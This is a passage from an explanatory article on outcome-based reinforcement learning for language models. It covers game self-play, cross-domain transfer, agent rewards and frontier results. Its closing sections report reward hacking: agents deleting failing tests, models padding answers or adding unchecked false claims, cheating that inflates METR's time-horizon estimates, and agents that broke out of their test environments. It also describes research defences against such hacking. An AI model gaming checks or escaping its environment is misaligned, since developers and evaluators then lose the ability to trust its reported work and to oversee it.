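If the first player's average reward is 0.4 and the second player's is −0.4, a win has an advantage of 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. When these averages were not subtracted, the model's reasoning traces shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and it only stated its moves.

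The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on 25,000 games played by the larger Qwen3-32B.

| Starting model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
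| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

None of the games involves school mathematics, so something more general must have improved. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for three reasoning patterns in the traces. Late in training, the model worked through a problem case by case in 72% of its games and 71% of its mathematics solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of its games but only 28% of its mathematics solutions.

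The two models that could already answer questions well or follow instructions gained much less, 2.0 and 1.4 points. Much of the improvement in the base models may therefore come from learning to write out their reasoning and finish with an answer. For both Qwen models, imitating recorded games produced more than half the gain that self-play did.

A model trained on games can also learn to exploit one opponent. When Liu and colleagues trained a model only against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate against that opponent rose from zero to 62.5%, but it improved less on the reasoning tests than the self-play model did. Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random. A more basic limit is that a game needs written rules that decide the winner, and no such rules exist for deciding whether a legal argument is useful.

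### Long tasks scored by their end state

An *agent* is a model that acts over many steps, for example by editing the files of a software project, running tests and deciding from the results what to change next. The training program gives the agent a starting environment and an instruction, and scores the environment when the agent stops. In software, the score may depend on whether a set of tests passes. The agent can take any route to the goal, and nobody has to judge the steps.

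When an agent's whole run gets one score, that score has to cover thousands of decisions. Suppose an agent finds excellent sources for a research report but misreads them at the end. GRPO would discourage the search along with the misreading. Motwani and colleagues point out that the problem is worse when the score comes from a rubric, because a single number must then summarise many criteria as well as many decisions.

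They propose expanding the task during training. The agent would first practise only collecting sources, then collecting and summarising them, and finally writing the whole report, with new criteria at each stage. They have not tested this. In their description, the judge compares only the outputs of the latest stage, while criteria from earlier stages stay in the reward. To apply those criteria, the judge would also need the earlier outputs, because a finished report may not reveal which sources the agent overlooked. Sources that look good by themselves may also prove wrong for the report.

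The end state can also look right for the wrong reason. An agent can pass a set of tests by deleting the ones that fail, or complete its task while damaging something that nobody checks.

### Whether mathematics and code improve other skills

Developers would need none of these rewards if training on checkable problems taught a model to reason about everything else. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT outcome training on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tasks in other subjects one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems made Qwen better at programming but did not help everywhere.

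Cheng and colleagues explain this by separating the choice of a method from carrying it out. In their mathematical model, training on one subject makes some methods more likely on similar-looking problems in other subjects, whether or not they work there. Suppose a language model facing a planning problem chooses method A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and only B and C work. It succeeds half the time if it makes no other mistakes. Its success rate falls to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, if training on mathematics leaves it with only A and B in the same proportions, and rises to 100% if training leaves it with only B and C.

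They found some support for this in Qwen's solutions to 240 questions. In 16 attempts at each question, the base model used an average of 3.24 different methods and the trained model used 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a method that the base model never used in its 16 attempts at that question. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that these methods were new to the base model.

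A planning puzzle called BoxNet provides stronger evidence that training can widen the range of problems a model can solve. After training on mathematics alone, Qwen solved 9.9% of these puzzles in a single attempt, up from 3.8%, and 51.0% within 1,024 attempts, up from 34.0%. Gemma also solved more of them within 1,024 attempts, although its single-attempt score fell. So training on mathematics can sometimes let a model solve planning problems it practically could not solve before, but a program can check the solutions to these puzzles too.

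Other experiments have had equally mixed results. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics raised a model's average score on puzzles from 9% to as much as 24% but made it worse at programming. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on almost any subject helped with mathematics, while logic and puzzles hardly improved unless the model was trained on them directly. The two papers' results on puzzles differ, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that transfer depends on the model and the test.

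In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) gave outcome training to three copies of Qwen3.5-4B, one on 100 single-player games, one on 100 mathematics problems and one on 100 programming problems. They then tested each copy on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection that includes algebra, geometry, graphs and games.

| Training | Reasoning Gym score (%) |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 56.04 |
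| Programming | 58.98 |
| Mathematics | 62.29 |
| Games | 63.48 |

Games led mathematics by only about one point. The choice of test problems probably does not explain that lead, but another training run could reverse it. Reasoning Gym also resembles the games more than most professional work does. The results on competition mathematics and software engineering were inconclusive.

A score gain from learning the answer format can easily look like transfer. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), training a model to find counterexamples raised its MATH-500 score from 13% to 65%. The starting score was so low largely because the model did not present its answers in the required form until fine-tuning taught it to.

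The reported gains in law and writing come from training on those subjects directly. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-4B-Base, using multiple-choice questions for law and rubrics for writing. The model's score on LawBench rose from 41.8 to 60.8, and its score on WritingBench from 33.7 to 67.4. Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning raised the scores to 64.5 and 71.2. The results show that outcome training can work in these fields, though a base model also gains a lot just by learning to answer questions. They provide no evidence that a model would learn law or writing from training on mathematics. In medicine, the gains from rubrics also came from training on medical questions.

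### Factual recall and invented facts

In the *SPIRAL* experiments, Qwen3-4B-Base's score on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, rose from 47.2% to 58.5% after self-play on games. The games cannot have taught the model facts about history or biology, so it must already have had the relevant knowledge from text prediction, and training helped it to use that knowledge or to reason about the questions. This fits well with the first thesis, that imitation supplies knowledge, which implies that a reward for winning games should teach a model no new facts about such subjects. The size of the gain is uncertain, however, because the starting score comes from a different test procedure, with worked examples in the prompt.

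Imitation can also bring out such knowledge better than outcome training does. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics solutions from a larger Qwen model, and it did better on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, than the copies trained on outcomes. The same solutions made Gemma worse at every task tested outside mathematics, perhaps because their style was less like that of its earlier training data.

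Outcome training may also encourage a model to invent facts. If a correct answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance earn 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, so the model should learn to guess. The transfer experiments described here did not measure whether training on mathematics has this effect.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured factual correctness after training with rubric rewards. In their medical run with the stronger judge, the panel's rating of it fell by 0.85 points on the seven-point scale. The answers became longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. Since most of the rubric weight rewarded mentioning things, the model could get a higher reward by adding claims without checking them. This kind of reward can therefore reduce accuracy, though one that heavily penalized false claims might improve it.

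### Frontier systems in 2026

The strongest current systems do well on some tasks without an answer key. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. When it came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored below 1%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7% with the Standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games. The same model scored 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts. Performance can therefore depend heavily on the software around the model.

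Creus Castanyer and colleagues also let GPT-6 Astra play Craftax, a survival game in which the player explores nine floors, gathers resources and prepares for later dangers. It earned 51.4% of the maximum reward, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 15.8% under the same conditions. Astra played only once, so its usual score could be quite different.

Mathematical research is more open-ended, because someone has to decide what is worth proving. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with formal proofs that a program can check, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. Even when a formal proof establishes that a theorem is true, mathematicians still have to judge whether it is important, and they have had little time to do that for these results.

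OpenAI has not published the training recipes for these systems, so crediting their results to outcome training is an inference. Outcome training plausibly contributed a lot, given how much computing power companies now seem to spend on it and how well it works in open experiments. But better text prediction, reasoning traces from earlier models and practice on similar games could also have contributed.

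### Reward hacking as the price of a loose objective

Every reward is a proxy for what the developer wants. There are few ways to pass a check on the answer to an arithmetic problem without doing the arithmetic, but a looser reward, such as a rubric for good advice, allows many ways to score well with a bad answer. Training reinforces any that the model finds. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns to open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, which satisfies the criterion "well-organized" whatever the answer contains.

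More training can therefore make a model worse. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes earlier work in which training against a learned reward model eventually lowered the score from a more reliable reward model. When Motwani and colleagues trained a model against a fixed rubric for fiction, the training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its starting version did not consistently improve.

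Researchers have tried to make these rewards harder to exploit:

- *Rubric Dropout* leaves out some criteria at random in each step, so that a single template cannot reliably earn the full reward.
- *RubricArmor* looks for defects in the rubrics and repairs them before training begins.
- Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a judge known biases on purpose. They can then see when a model starts to exploit them, which is hard to detect in ordinary training because several subtle biases act at once.

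Rubrics can also make an exact check stricter. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), some researchers use them to penalise unsound steps in mathematics solutions whose final answers are correct. Another group found that combining exact checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than either alone.

The same problem affects measurements of what models can do. The research organisation METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR put this at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and at more than 270 hours if it counts as success, though it considers neither figure robust. An evaluator who checked only the end state would have reported the higher figure, and training that scored only the end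 state would have rewarded the cheating. Some agents in 2026 also broke out of the environments in which developers were testing them.
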